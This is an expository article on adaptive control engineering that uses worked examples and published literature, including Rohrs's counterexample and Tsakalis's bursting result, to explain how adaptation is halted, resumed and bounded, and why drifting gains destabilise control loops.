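# Halting, resuming and bounding adaptive controllers

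## What is an adaptive controller, and what can be halted in it?

An adaptive controller uses measurements to adjust its own parameters while it operates. Research began in the early 1950s with autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which fly in such a wide range of conditions that any one set of parameters works well in only a small part of that range. Engineers have since used adaptive controllers in rockets, robots and chemical plants, usually where some property of the machine is unknown beforehand or changes during use.

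Adaptation can make a controller's parameters worse, and the basic idea of adaptation sets no limit on how far they can change. Control engineers therefore try to prove, before the controller runs, that its parameters will stay below some finite value. They also provide ways to halt and resume the adaptation. "Halt" is ambiguous because several parts of an adaptive controller can stop separately.

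### The parts of the controller

The plant is the physical process under control, such as an aircraft or a distillation column. Its state is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how it will behave. For an aircraft, these are its speeds, angles and rates of rotation. Feedback means computing the plant's input from measurements of the plant. In the simplest kind of feedback, the controller multiplies a measured deviation by a number, called the gain, and applies the result to oppose the deviation.

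In a fixed-gain controller, engineers choose the gain before service and it stays the same. In gain scheduling, engineers work out a table of gains for different conditions, and the controller looks up the entry for, say, the current airspeed. The table does not change in flight, so after damage to a wing the controller still looks up the gain for an intact one. An adaptive controller changes the gain according to how the plant has responded. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace this distinction to a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender, in which an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

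*Adaptive Control*, a lecture course by the Boeing engineer Lavretsky, opens with the example of controlling an aircraft's roll. The designer does not know how strongly the air damps the roll or how effective the ailerons are, but does know how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. The designer specifies this response in a reference model, a small simulation that runs alongside the aircraft and computes the desired roll rate from the same stick input. The tracking error is the plant's actual output minus the desired output, here the actual roll rate minus the model's. The aileron command is the sum of one gain times the roll rate and another gain times the stick input. An adaptation law, the rule that updates the parameters, changes each gain at a rate proportional to minus the tracking error times the signal that gain multiplies. If the aircraft rolls to the right faster than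 the model, the gain on roll rate falls, and the ailerons push less hard in that direction.

Annaswamy and Fradkov write the general scheme as two equations. The control law, u = C₁(θ, φ, t), computes the command u from the current parameters θ and the available data φ. The adaptation law, θ' = C₂(θ, φ, t), gives the parameters' rate of change, θ'. The parameters are therefore part of the controller's memory, and their present values depend on everything that has happened since the start.

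### Bounded, convergent, ultimately bounded

A signal is bounded if it stays below some fixed finite limit for all time. It is convergent if it settles towards a single value. A sine wave is bounded but does not converge. The logarithm of time is unbounded, even though its slope shrinks to zero and it appears to level off on a chart. An engineer therefore cannot conclude that a parameter is bounded just because it is slowing down.

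Ultimate boundedness is a weaker property that suits plants with persistent disturbances, where exact convergence cannot be expected. A signal is uniformly ultimately bounded with bound B if, from any start within some region, it comes within B after a finite time and stays there. That time may depend on how far away the signal starts, but not on when the run begins. One of Lavretsky's examples has two variables whose squared distance from the origin, V, changes at the rate −2V(V − 9). This rate is negative outside the circle of radius 3, so every trajectory that starts outside moves inwards and enters any slightly larger circle in finite time, but it need not continue to the centre.

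That calculation is an instance of a method the Russian mathematician Alexander Lyapunov published in 1892, which generalises an observation about energy. A mass on a spring with friction loses energy as long as it moves, so we know it must come to rest without solving for its motion. In Lyapunov's method, a function V replaces the energy. It is zero when the state and parameters have their intended values, positive otherwise, and never increases as the system moves. V therefore cannot exceed its initial value, so if it also becomes arbitrarily large whenever the state or a parameter does, both must stay bounded.

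### One unstable variable, one adaptive gain

The smallest useful example has one state variable x, which should be zero, so that x is also the tracking error. The plant is

x' = x + u.

Left alone, with u = 0, x grows exponentially. The control is u = −kx, which gives x' = (1 − k)x. The variable therefore shrinks when k is above 1 and grows when k is below 1. A designer who knew the plant could set k = 2 and have x' = −x. The adaptive designer does not know the plant's coefficient and lets the gain rise for as long as x differs from zero:

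k' = g·x², with g = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0.

The obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function, x²/2, fails. Its rate of change is (1 − k)x², which is positive until k reaches 1, and x really does grow during that time. The University of Illinois' *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture notes, works through the same failure for the whole family x' = θx + u with θ unknown. The remedy there is to let V depend on the parameter as well as the state. For the present case that gives

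V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/(2g).

The state term contributes x·x' = (1 − k)x² to the rate of change, and the parameter term contributes (k − 2)k'/g = (k − 2)x². The terms in k cancel, leaving V' = −x², which is never positive. V starts at 1/2 + 4/2 = 2.5, so neither term can exceed 2.5 afterwards. This means x² and (k − 2)² never exceed 5, so |x| and |k − 2| stay below 2.24. The controller doesn't use the number 2, which appears only in the proof.

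To prove that x goes to zero, and not only that it stays bounded, engineers use Barbalat's lemma: if a function approaches a finite limit and its slope does not change too abruptly, the slope approaches zero. V falls and cannot go below zero, so it has a limit. Its slope is −x², which changes at a bounded rate because x and k are bounded. Hence x² tends to zero, and so does x.

This example is simple enough to solve exactly. The rate of change of x² is 2(1 − k)x², which equals 2(1 − k)k' when g = 1, and integrating gives

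x² + (k − 1)² = 2.

The pair (k, x) starts at k = 0, x = 1 and moves along a circle. While k is below 1, x climbs, and it peaks at 1.41 when k passes 1, about 0.62 time units into the run. Then x falls to below 0.1 by time 3, and k levels off at 2.41. The Lyapunov bounds (2.24 for x, 4.24 for k) are correct but loose, as bounds proved without solving the equations usually are.

The choice of g matters more than you would expect from the proof. For a general g, the peak of x is √((1 + g)/g) and the final gain is 1 + √(1 + g). With g = 0.01, the gain ends at 2.005, but x first reaches 10. With g = 100, x hardly rises above 1 and the gain ends at 11. Both runs are bounded and converge, but V' ≤ 0 does not guarantee that a plant would survive an x of 10.

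Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, prove more generally that for any plant x' = ax + bu with output y = cx, the law k' = y² keeps the gain bounded and brings the output to zero, provided that the product cb is positive. *Distributed adaptive stabilization* (2021) credits the seminal work on such gain laws to Byrnes and Willems. The designer need not know a, b or c, only the direction in which the control acts. If that direction is reversed in the running example, the same law yields x = 1/(1 − t), and both state and gain become infinite at time 1. The theorem also assumes that no outside disturbance acts on the plant, and Berger and colleagues give a case in which a bounded disturbance makes the gain grow forever.

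### Good tracking with wrong parameters

In the running example, x goes to zero even though the controller has not correctly identified the plant. The gain in the University of Illinois notes is k = θ̂ + 1, where θ̂ is an estimate of the plant's coefficient θ. The true coefficient is 1, but the final estimate is 1.41. If the run had started from x(0) = 2, the final estimate would have been 2.24 for the same plant. The notes accordingly describe the procedure as an exhaustive search through gains that ends when one of them works, and warn that behaviour during the search may be poor.

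Different gains can hold a plant at a constant command equally well, as an example with two parameters shows. Lavretsky takes the plant x' = x + 3u, a reference model x_m' = −4x_m + 4r with command r, and a controller u = k₁x + k₂r. The ideal gains, k₁ = −5/3 and k₂ = 4/3, make the plant identical to the model. Now suppose the command is constant at r = 4. To hold x at 4, the controller needs only k₁ + k₂ = −1/3, which infinitely many pairs satisfy. The pair k₁ = −1, k₂ = 2/3 holds x at 4 with no error, so the constant command doesn't reveal that the plant would respond to a new command at half the intended speed.

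Persistent excitation rules this out by requiring the signals to vary enough to determine every parameter. Let v be the vector of signals that the parameters multiply, here (x, r). There must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t, the integral of vvᵀ from t to t + T exceeds α times the identity matrix. This means that, within every window, v must have some minimum strength along every direction of parameter space. The constant pair (4, 4) fails this condition because it lies along only one direction. When Lavretsky replaces the constant command with 4 sin(3t), both the tracking error and the parameter errors go to zero in simulation.

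For linear plants, a command containing m sine waves is enough for 2m parameters, but no such rule is available for nonlinear plants. Lavretsky simulates a nonlinear plant with six adaptive parameters and a command of four sine waves, more than the linear rule requires, and gets good tracking but poor parameter estimates. Most adaptive control does without persistent excitation. Its theorems primarily guarantee small tracking error and bounded signals, and Annaswamy and Fradkov describe accurate parameters as a further goal that designers pursue once stability is secure. The parameters kept when an adaptive controller is stopped therefore may not describe the plant.

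### Four kinds of halt

Freezing the parameters means setting C₂ to zero while C₁ keeps running. The controller continues to use the last parameter values, so it becomes a fixed-gain controller with gains that nobody chose in advance. In the running example, the outcome depends on when the freeze happens. Freezing at time 1 holds k at 1.69 and x then decays, but freezing at time 0.3 holds k at 0.40 and x grows exponentially. Resuming means switching the adaptation law on again, normally from the held value. Berger and colleagues describe an adaptation law that automatically stops updating the gain whenever the output is within a chosen distance of zero and starts again when the output leaves that band. With a band of 0.1, the gain in the running example stops at 2.35 and x continues to decay.

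Removing the adaptive part of the command requires another part to remain. Lavretsky recommends such a design, a robust baseline controller with an adaptive addition, because robust control copes better with disturbances and fast changes while adaptive control copes better with constant or slowly varying unknowns. The total command is then the sum of the two, and a halt deletes the adaptive term. The running example has no baseline, so deleting −kx leaves the unstable plant x' = x. With a baseline term of −1.5x, x would still decay. Resuming restores the deleted term, which can make the command jump. With k = 2.41 and x = 0.5, for example, u changes by 1.2 at once. The restored value of k may also be a poor one if the adaptation law kept running during the halt, because it was updating a parameter that had no influence on the plant, an accumulation engineers call windup.

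A handover to a fallback controller replaces the whole of C₁ with a simpler controller that has been verified separately. Unlike deleting the adaptive term, this protects against faults in the baseline controller and the software around it. It works only from the recoverable set, the states in which the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. Resuming means returning command to the adaptive controller, with its parameters and reference model updated to match the plant, which has changed while under other control. The choice between a handover and the milder halts, discussed later, depends on what has failed.

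If the physical process is stopped, the controller has nothing to control. Operators can shut down a chemical reactor, given time. An aircraft in flight can be stopped only by landing it, and in the running example setting u = 0 doesn't stop the process, because x runs away. Resuming means starting the process again from a new initial state, and someone has to decide whether to keep the old parameters. Suppose the running example restarts at x = 1 each time and keeps its gain. The first run ends at k = 1 + √2, the second at 1 + √3, and the ninety-ninth at 11. Every run satisfies the Lyapunov proof, but with enough restarts the gain exceeds any limit.

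## Why do adaptive parameters grow without limit?

The gain of the running example can grow past any limit through repeated restarts, or in one uninterrupted run if a disturbance persists. The Lyapunov proof assumes that x can settle at exactly zero. On a real machine, a steady wind, a sensor that reads slightly high or electrical hum keeps x away from zero, and under the law k' = g·x² the gain rises whenever x is not zero.

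### Drift under a constant disturbance

Add a constant disturbance d to the plant and leave the controller as it was, with g = 1:

x' = x + u + d, u = −kx, k' = x².

Substituting for u gives x' = −(k − 1)x + d. Once k is above 1, x moves towards the value at which the two terms cancel, d/(k − 1). With a fixed gain x would stay there, and the engineer would have a small constant offset to live with. With the adaptive gain, the offset enters the adaptation law:

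k' ≈ d²/(k − 1)².

If we multiply both sides by (k − 1)², the left side becomes the rate of change of (k − 1)³/3 and the right side is the constant d². Integrating gives

k − 1 ≈ (3d²t)^(1/3) and x ≈ (d/(3t))^(1/3).

So the gain grows without limit while the error shrinks. For d = 0.1, the formula gives k as 4.1 at time 1,000, 32 at time 1,000,000 and about 312 at time 1,000,000,000. Over the same period, the error x falls from 0.032 to 0.0032 to 0.00032, and the command u settles towards −0.1, which cancels the disturbance. This parameter drift is hard to notice because neither the error nor the command grows.

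The cube root is an approximation, but we can prove that k grows without limit. Suppose k stayed below some finite limit. Since k never falls, it would converge, and the integral of x² over the whole run would be finite. By Barbalat's lemma, x would then tend to zero. But with k bounded, x' would tend to d, which is 0.1, so x could not tend to zero. This contradiction shows that k has no finite limit.

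The Lyapunov function from the undisturbed case, V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/2, shows where the proof fails. Its rate of change is now

V' = −x² + dx.

The new term dx is larger than x² when 0 < x < d, so V' is positive on that whole strip, and the drifting solution lies in it as soon as k exceeds 2. Despite the disturbance, k and x would still be ultimately bounded if V' were negative everywhere outside some finite region. But the strip extends to infinity in the k direction because no term in V' limits k. Replacing the 2 in V by a larger number narrows the strip, but it still extends to infinity.

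From the growth law, the gain reaches 1 + M at about time M³/(3d²), so halving the disturbance quadruples this time. A smaller adaptation rate g only delays the growth, by replacing d² with gd². The gain also grows without limit when the disturbance averages to zero, because the adaptation law squares x before integrating it. For d = D·sin(ωt), the gain follows (1.5D²t)^(1/3) once k is well above ω.

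Sensor errors act in the same way. If the controller receives y = x + n in place of x, then y obeys

y' = −(k − 1)y + (n' − n),

which is the disturbed equation again with n' − n in the role of d. A constant sensor offset therefore causes the same drift as a constant force of equal size. A rapid vibration in the reading is worse, since n' is proportional to its frequency.

In *Lyapunov-Based Output-Feedback Adaptive Stabilization of Minimum Phase Second-Order Systems*, Sane, Bernstein and Sussmann simulated this adaptation law on an unstable second-order plant. Without disturbances, the output went to zero and the gain stayed bounded. When they added measurement noise made of two small sine waves, or a single sinusoidal force on the plant, the output stayed bounded but the gain diverged. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984)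 lists parameter drift first among five ways that disturbances and unmodelled dynamics destabilise adaptive controllers. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this slow instability as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback with constant parameters.

### Bursting

In the running example, k can only rise, and any k above 1 stabilises the modelled plant. Most adaptation laws let parameters move both ways, so the parameters can also drift to values that make the loop unstable. The output then grows rapidly, and its large swings carry far more information about the plant than the quiet period did. The adaptation law uses this information to correct the parameters, and the loop becomes quiet again, after which the drift can restart. Engineers call these episodes bursts. They are a problem because a smaller disturbance does not necessarily cause a smaller burst.

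Tsakalis (1997) built a small example in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*. The plant is y' = u + d, the reference model is y_m' = −y_m + r, and the controller is u = θ₁r + θ₂y. The correct parameters are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1. The controller keeps θ₁ between 0.3 and 3 and θ₂ between −4 and 4. The disturbance d never exceeds 0.5 in size. The run alternates between two phases.

- For 85 time units the command is weak, 0.1(sin t + sin 4t), and the disturbance is d = −5y, cut off at ±0.5. As long as y is small, the cut-off has no effect and the plant behaves exactly like y' = u − 5y. The controller that makes this plant match the model is u = r + 4y, so θ₂ moves towards 4.
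- For the next 15 time units the disturbance is absent and the command is 1. The plant is y' = u again, and with θ₂ near 4 the loop is y' = 4y + r, in which y can grow a hundredfold in little more than one time unit. The resulting error drives θ₂ back and the loop recovers.

In the simulation, a large burst occurred at the start of each strong-command phase, and the bursts did not die out during the run. A smaller disturbance does not remove them. Tsakalis points out that a weaker command and a longer first phase produce the same behaviour, with bursts of essentially the same size.

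His general result concerns the estimation problem inside such controllers. The output is y = wᵀθ* + d, where w is a vector of measured signals, θ* the true parameter vector and d a disturbance of size at most δ. The designer knows that θ* lies in some bounded convex set M. Tsakalis considers every algorithm that meets four conditions:

- its estimate at any time depends only on data up to that time;
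- when the data contain no disturbance and w is persistently exciting, the estimate converges to the true parameters;
- the estimate moves at finite speed;
- it stays inside M.

For every such algorithm, and for every δ however small, some signals and some disturbance make the error between predicted and actual output return again and again to nearly

(largest size of w) × (distance from θ* to the farthest point of M) + δ.

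The proof constructs the bursts in two steps. Let θ₀ be the point of M farthest from θ*. First, let the signals w be persistently exciting but so weak that wᵀ(θ₀ − θ*) never exceeds δ, and let the disturbance equal wᵀ(θ₀ − θ*). The output is then y = wᵀθ₀, so the data fit the wrong parameters perfectly, and by the second condition the estimate converges to θ₀. Second, when w rises to full strength in the direction of θ₀ − θ*, the whole parameter error appears in the output at once. Repeating the two steps produces bursts indefinitely.

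In Tsakalis's example, the farthest point from (1, −1) that the limits allow is (3, 4), at a distance of 5.39. The estimation error can therefore reach 5.39 with signals of size 1, even if the disturbance is only a millionth. Without the set M, the same construction lets an arbitrarily small disturbance drive the estimate to any point in parameter space, and a series of ever more distant targets makes the estimate unbounded.

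In practice, unmodelled dynamics can produce this worst case, which requires a disturbance that follows the signals exactly. An independent gust of wind is unlikely to do that, but unmodelled dynamics respond to the same inputs as the rest of the plant. Tsakalis shows how to obtain the effect from stable unmodelled dynamics with high-frequency inputs.

If a plant's true parameters change slowly, large errors can occur without any disturbance. While w is zero, the true parameters can move from one end of M to the other without producing any error, so the estimate does not change. When w returns, an algorithm that converges exactly under excitation has an error of at least the size of w times the diameter of M, 8.4 in the example. A slower change in the plant delays this error but does not lower the bound. Tsakalis concludes that the cause is the aim of fitting recent data, not any particular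 update formula.

One attempted fix for drift can cause bursts. Sane and colleagues describe a law that lets the gain k decay slowly, k' = −σk + y², with σ small and positive. On an unstable plant, when the output stays near zero, the gain decays until it no longer stabilises the loop, and a burst follows even without a disturbance.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Tsakalis's bursts occur when the gain is wrong for the designer's model of the plant. A gain can also drift to a value that still suits the model but is wrong for the real machine, because the model leaves out fast behaviour such as actuator lag. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his co-authors made this problem the central dispute of adaptive control in the early 1980s.

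By then several groups had proved that adaptive controllers are stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros. The relative degree determines how far the output lags behind the input at high frequencies. This assumption allowed a design in which the part of the loop outside the adaptation law never lags by more than 90 degrees. Every real plant lags by more than that at some frequency.

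The version in the literature is the one that Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, published. The designer believes that the plant is y' = −y + 2u. In the actual plant, a second-order lag stands between the command u and the quantity v that acts on y:

y' = −y + 2v, v'' + 30v' + 229v = 229u.

The lag is well damped and delays slow commands by only about 0.13 seconds, while the part of the plant that the designer modelled has a time constant of one second. The reference model is y_m' = −3y_m + 3r and the controller is u = k_y·y + k_r·r, with both gains adapting at unit rate. The ideal gains for the modelled plant are k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The runs start near these values, at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, where the true loop is stable.

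A standard stability test shows that, with constant gains, the third-order loop stays stable until k_y falls to about −17, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The modelled plant would be stable at any negative k_y.

Rohrs and colleagues then varied the command r and an unmeasured disturbance d added to the output.

| Command r | Disturbance d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within a 20-second run |
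| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output settles, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | output settles, k_y drifts, then unstable |

A further run with a less damped lag became unstable under a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t, about as quickly as the run with 0.5 sin 8t.

Rohrs and colleagues trace the growth to the adaptation law, which multiplies the error by a signal, integrates the product and multiplies the result by the signal again. Suppose the signal is b + c·sin(ωt) and the error is a·sin(ωt + φ). Their product has the average ½ac·cos φ, so its integral, the parameter, grows like ½ac·t·cos φ. Multiplying by the signal again produces a sine wave at the original frequency whose amplitude also grows with t. The ratio of output to input therefore has no upper limit, and they call the operation an infinite-gain operator.

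The system can become unstable in two ways. At 16.1 radians per second, the rest of the loop lags by 180 degrees, so corrective feedback becomes reinforcing. The oscillation grows until the loop gain exceeds one and everything diverges. In the first run, this happened while the adaptive gains were still well inside their stable range. At 8 radians per second, the lag is only 133 degrees and the oscillation does not build up this way, but the persistent error still moves k_y until it leaves the stable range, as in the last two runs of the table.

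The cube-root law accounts for the run with a constant disturbance. Slow feedback reduces the disturbance in the measured output to d/(1 − 2k_y), so (1 − 2k_y)³ grows at a rate of 6d². For d = 3, k_y reaches −17 after about 800 seconds. The oscillation then takes time to build up, which agrees with a published run of 1,120 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues also report that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance remaining at the output.

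### The claim about adaptive control and the replies

From this example and similar analyses of other algorithms, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) concluded in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that engineers could use none of the algorithms they considered with confidence, because instability would result with high probability. This conclusion covered nearly the whole field, including model-reference controllers and the self-tuning regulator of Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark, which re-estimates a plant model and redesigns the controller as it runs.

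The simulations behind that first version contained errors and showed instability from disturbances of a few millionths. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, thanked Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic for finding the errors. The constant disturbance in the corrected run is 3, a million times larger. This makes the example less alarming, because by the growth law above, a constant disturbance of three millionths with zero command would need about 25 million years to bring k_y to −17. A persistent disturbance of any size still destabilises the loop eventually, as the group maintained, but an engineer needs to know how long that takes.

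The published paper of 1985 also narrowed the conclusion to the algorithms as originally presented. Rohrs and colleagues allow their use where a switch to a known stable backup controller, or another safeguard, can guarantee stability. They are cautious about persistent excitation as a possible remedy. The command that destabilised the first run was a constant plus one sine wave, which by the usual count is enough to determine two parameters. The excitation has to lie at low frequencies, where the designer's model is accurate, and has to outweigh the disturbance. Filtering the error, another suggestion of the time, only moves the destabilising input to a lower frequency.

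Åström had studied the example in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983), and the journal printed his commentary directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He accepted the simulations and gave a simpler explanation for them. As in Lavretsky's example with two gains, a constant command fixes only the sum of the gains, here k_y + k_r = 1/2, so the adaptation law has a line of equilibrium points, and a disturbance pushes the gains along it. Two points on that line, k_y = −1 with k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −17 with k_r = 17.5, hold a constant output equally well, but at the second the true loop is about to oscillate. A sinusoidal command leaves a single equilibrium point, whose position and stability depend on the command's frequency.

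Åström therefore thought the fault lay in adapting without adequate data. He advised engineers to monitor the excitation and, when it is poor, either add a test signal or switch the adaptation off, and he noted that several practical controllers already did so. He summarized this as "don't fit a model to bad data". The rule addresses the drift seen with constant commands. It helps less with the first run, where the data were plentiful but came from a frequency at which the model was wrong, unless "bad data" includes that case. By recommending a monitor, Åström in effect conceded the group's narrower point, since the algorithms as originally published had none.

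The dispute ended in collaboration: Rohrs and his co-author Gunter Stein joined Åström in writing *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

### Least squares with forgetting

In the laws discussed so far the designer fixes the adaptation rate. Recursive least squares, which self-tuning regulators commonly use, computes its own rate, and that rate can grow exponentially. The method chooses the parameters θ that best fit all past measurements y = wᵀθ. To follow a plant that changes, it discounts old data, multiplying their weight at each step by a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1. The update is

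θ(t) = θ(t−1) + P(t)w(t)·[y(t) − w(t)ᵀθ(t−1)],

P(t)⁻¹ = λP(t−1)⁻¹ + w(t)w(t)ᵀ.

The gain matrix P determines how far a given prediction error moves the parameters. Its inverse measures the accumulated information. Each step discards a fraction 1 − λ of that information and adds what the new measurement contributes. If the signals are persistently exciting, the new information offsets the loss and P stays bounded. But if w has no component along some direction, no new information arrives there, and P grows in that direction by a factor of 1/λ at every step. With λ = 0.99, it doubles every 69 steps and grows about 23,000-fold after 1,000.

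This growth is a case of windup. It has no visible effect until the next informative sample, because P matters only when w has a component in that direction. For example, with a single parameter and P = 1, a measurement with w = 0.01 and a noise error of 0.05 moves the estimate by 0.0005. After 1,000 steps without information, the same measurement moves it by 3.5. A self-tuning regulator that bases its control law on that estimate can then produce a burst, which supplies information, shrinks P and starts the cycle again.

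Good control makes growth in P more likely, because a chemical plant held steadily at its set point produces almost constant signals, which are not persistently exciting. Setting λ = 1 gives old data the same weight as new data, so P cannot grow. But P then shrinks as data accumulate, and the estimator responds less and less to the changes in the plant that the controller was made adaptive to handle.

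### The MIT rule and the first failures

Engineers encountered unstable adaptation in flight before they had a theory of it. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, list MIT's model-reference system on the F-101A fighter among the early test programmes, along with Honeywell's system on the X-15, which later had a fatal accident. In another set of Lund slides, Bernhardsson and Åström call this the "brave period", when engineers went straight from an idea to flight tests without analysing stability, and they report disasters.

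The MIT system gave its name to a simple adaptation law, the MIT rule: move each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error at that moment. A small case shows why its failures looked unpredictable. Let the plant be y'' + y' + y = θr and the model y_m'' + y_m' + y_m = r, so that the right value of θ is 1. The rule gives θ' = −γ·e·y_m, where e = y − y_m and γ is the adaptation rate. For a constant command, y_m settles at r, and differentiating the error equation once gives

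e''' + e'' + e' + γr²e = 0.

The solutions decay only if γr² is below 1. With γ = 0.1, the solutions converge for a command of 3, but for a command of 3.5 both the error and the parameter oscillate with growing amplitude. A test pilot could have flown such a controller safely for hours and then lost control after a larger stick movement. Laws derived from a Lyapunov function removed this dependence on the size of the command for plants that meet the proofs' assumptions, which led the field to the algorithms that Rohrs criticized.

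Anderson and Dehghani (2007), in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, judged that engineers now understand bursting, the Rohrs counterexample and the failures of the MIT rule, and have ways to mitigate them. They distinguished these from a difficulty that no adaptation law removes, which is that a designer who does not know the plant may set a goal it cannot practically meet. Any adaptive algorithm has to cope with that possibility.

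## Why does unbounded adaptation count as failure while the process still tracks well?

An operator who watched the running example drift would see the error shrink and the command settle near −0.1. Only the gain k keeps growing, and nobody needs to look at k to run the process. Control engineers still count this as failure, and their argument has four premises:

- A claim of stability covers every signal in the loop, including the controller's parameters.
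- Every real plant has unmodelled dynamics and limits on its actuators.
- On such a plant, some finite gain makes the loop unstable.
- The tracking error gives no warning before the gain reaches that value.

If all four hold, a gain that grows without bound will eventually exceed the value at which the loop becomes unstable, without anyone noticing.

### How well the premises hold

Berger and colleagues take the strict view of stability, which requires every signal to stay bounded. In their example, a bounded disturbance makes the gain grow without limit. The error still goes to zero, but they call the controller impracticable because of the unbounded gain.

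Other definitions are looser. Morse (1990), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Parameter Adaptive Control*, divides an adaptive system into a process, a controller with adjustable parameters, and a tuner that adjusts them. He calls a tuner stabilising if the states of the process and the controller stay bounded under every bounded input. This excludes the parameters, so the drifting controller meets his definition. His main theorem still assumes bounded parameters, because the proof requires them. The first premise is therefore partly a convention, and the practical case for it depends on the other three.

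The premise about a destabilising gain needs some care. Rohrs and colleagues wrote that any unmodelled dynamics at all would make the loop unstable once the gains grew far enough. This is too strong. If a single actuator lag of 0.1 seconds stands between command and plant in the running example, the undisturbed loop obeys

0.1x'' + 0.9x' + (k − 1)x = 0,

which is stable for every k above 1. Their narrower claim is correct: high gain destabilises every plant whose relative degree is three or more, even if the designer modelled it perfectly. A second lag raises the relative degree of the running example to three. A pure time delay also makes high gain unstable, and every digital controller has some delay between measurement and command, so the premise holds for practically any machine.

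### The running example with two actuator lags

Suppose the command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each before it acts on x, and measure time in seconds. For a constant gain and a constant disturbance d, the loop obeys

0.01x''' + 0.19x'' + 0.8x' + (k − 1)x = d.

A third-order equation with positive coefficients is stable when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(k − 1), or k < 16.2. At k = 16.2 the loop oscillates at 8.9 radians per second.

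The lags do not change the steady offset, d/(k − 1), so the cube-root growth law still applies. With d = 0.1, the gain reaches 16.2 after 15.2³/(3 × 0.1²) ≈ 117,000 seconds, or about 33 hours.

| Time | Gain k | Error x | Time for an oscillation to shrink by 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.8 | 0.021 | 0.6 s |
| 10 hours | 11.3 | 0.010 | 1.6 s |
| 24 hours | 14.7 | 0.007 | 5.9 s |
| 33 hours | 16.2 | 0.007 | does not shrink |

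The error is smallest just before the loop becomes unstable. After that, any ripple grows, slowly at first and then very fast, because a larger x² raises the gain faster. A ripple of 0.0001 would take roughly half an hour to reach 1. The loop cannot recover by itself, since the law k' = x² never lowers k.

An actuator limit changes the failure from a growing oscillation to a sustained one. If the command cannot exceed 1 in size, the oscillation stops growing when x swings by about 0.06 either way, about nine times the error just before. The actuator then sweeps its full range and back 1.4 times a second until it wears out. The limit also prevents recovery once x exceeds 0.9, because even a full opposing command cannot then overcome the plant's own growth and the disturbance together, whatever the gain.

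The last premise holds for the size of the error under a steady disturbance, but other measurements give warning. A vibration of amplitude a at 8.9 radians per second appears in x with amplitude 1.8a/(16.2 − k). If a is 0.001, the vibration outgrows the steady offset after about 31 hours, which leaves less than two hours' notice. A small test command would reveal the problem much earlier, because the oscillations it causes take ten times as long to die out after a day as after an hour.

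The argument also doesn't establish how soon the failure comes. A rocket stage that burned for ten minutes under the same disturbance would finish without a problem, at a gain of 3.6. With d = 1 the loop becomes unstable after 20 minutes, and with d = 0.01 after 135 days. An engineer who knows the disturbance and the lags can therefore show that a drifting controller is safe for a short mission, but adaptive control is meant largely for plants where these are uncertain. Bounding the gain removes the dependence on time, although a bound of 20 would not help here.

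### Parameters that drift without affecting the command

When a controller has several parameters, they can drift in a direction that leaves the command unchanged. Whether this drift counts as failure depends on why the command does not change.

Drifting gains can make the loop unstable without causing any tracking error while the command is constant. In Lavretsky's example with a constant command r, any gains with k₁ + k₂ = −1/3 give x' = −3k₂(x − r), so once x equals r it stays there whatever k₂ is. But the loop is already unstable if k₂ has drifted below zero, where the smallest disturbance sends x away from r, or far upwards, where any actuator lag makes the loop oscillate.

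In the other case the controller is overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to determine the command. Suppose a designer writes the single gain of the running example as a product, u = −pqx. Doubling p and halving q then leaves the command unchanged, whatever the signal. If p grows without limit while pq stays at 2, the process behaves exactly as it would with a fixed gain of 2, so the control has not failed.

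The drift can still do harm by changing how fast the controller adapts. A common type of law changes each factor in proportion to its influence on the product, p' = qx² and q' = px², so the product changes at the rate (p² + q²)x². With p = q = 1.41 this rate is 4x², but with p = 100 and q = 0.02 it is 10,000x². The two controllers respond identically until the next disturbance, when the second changes its gain 2,500 times as fast.

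Computer arithmetic also limits how far parameters can safely drift. If the gain is a difference, u = −(p − q)x, and both parameters drift to ten million, a computer that stores them in the usual 32-bit format can represent only whole numbers at that size. A gain of 2.41 becomes 2 or 3, and adaptation steps smaller than one half are lost to rounding. Unbounded drift in an overparameterised controller is therefore a hidden hazard, and a proof that bounds only the product or difference of the parameters does not rule it out. The simplest fix is to remove the redundant parameter.

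### Controllers that raise the gain on purpose

One family of adaptive controllers deliberately raises the gain without identifying the plant, which might seem to contradict the argument. These controllers rely on what Berger and colleagues call the high-gain property. If a plant x' = ax + bu with output y = cx has a positive product cb, the constant gain (μ + a)/(cb) makes the output decay at any chosen rate μ, and any larger gain makes it decay faster. The law k' = y² can therefore raise the gain until the output dies away, at which point the gain stops growing.

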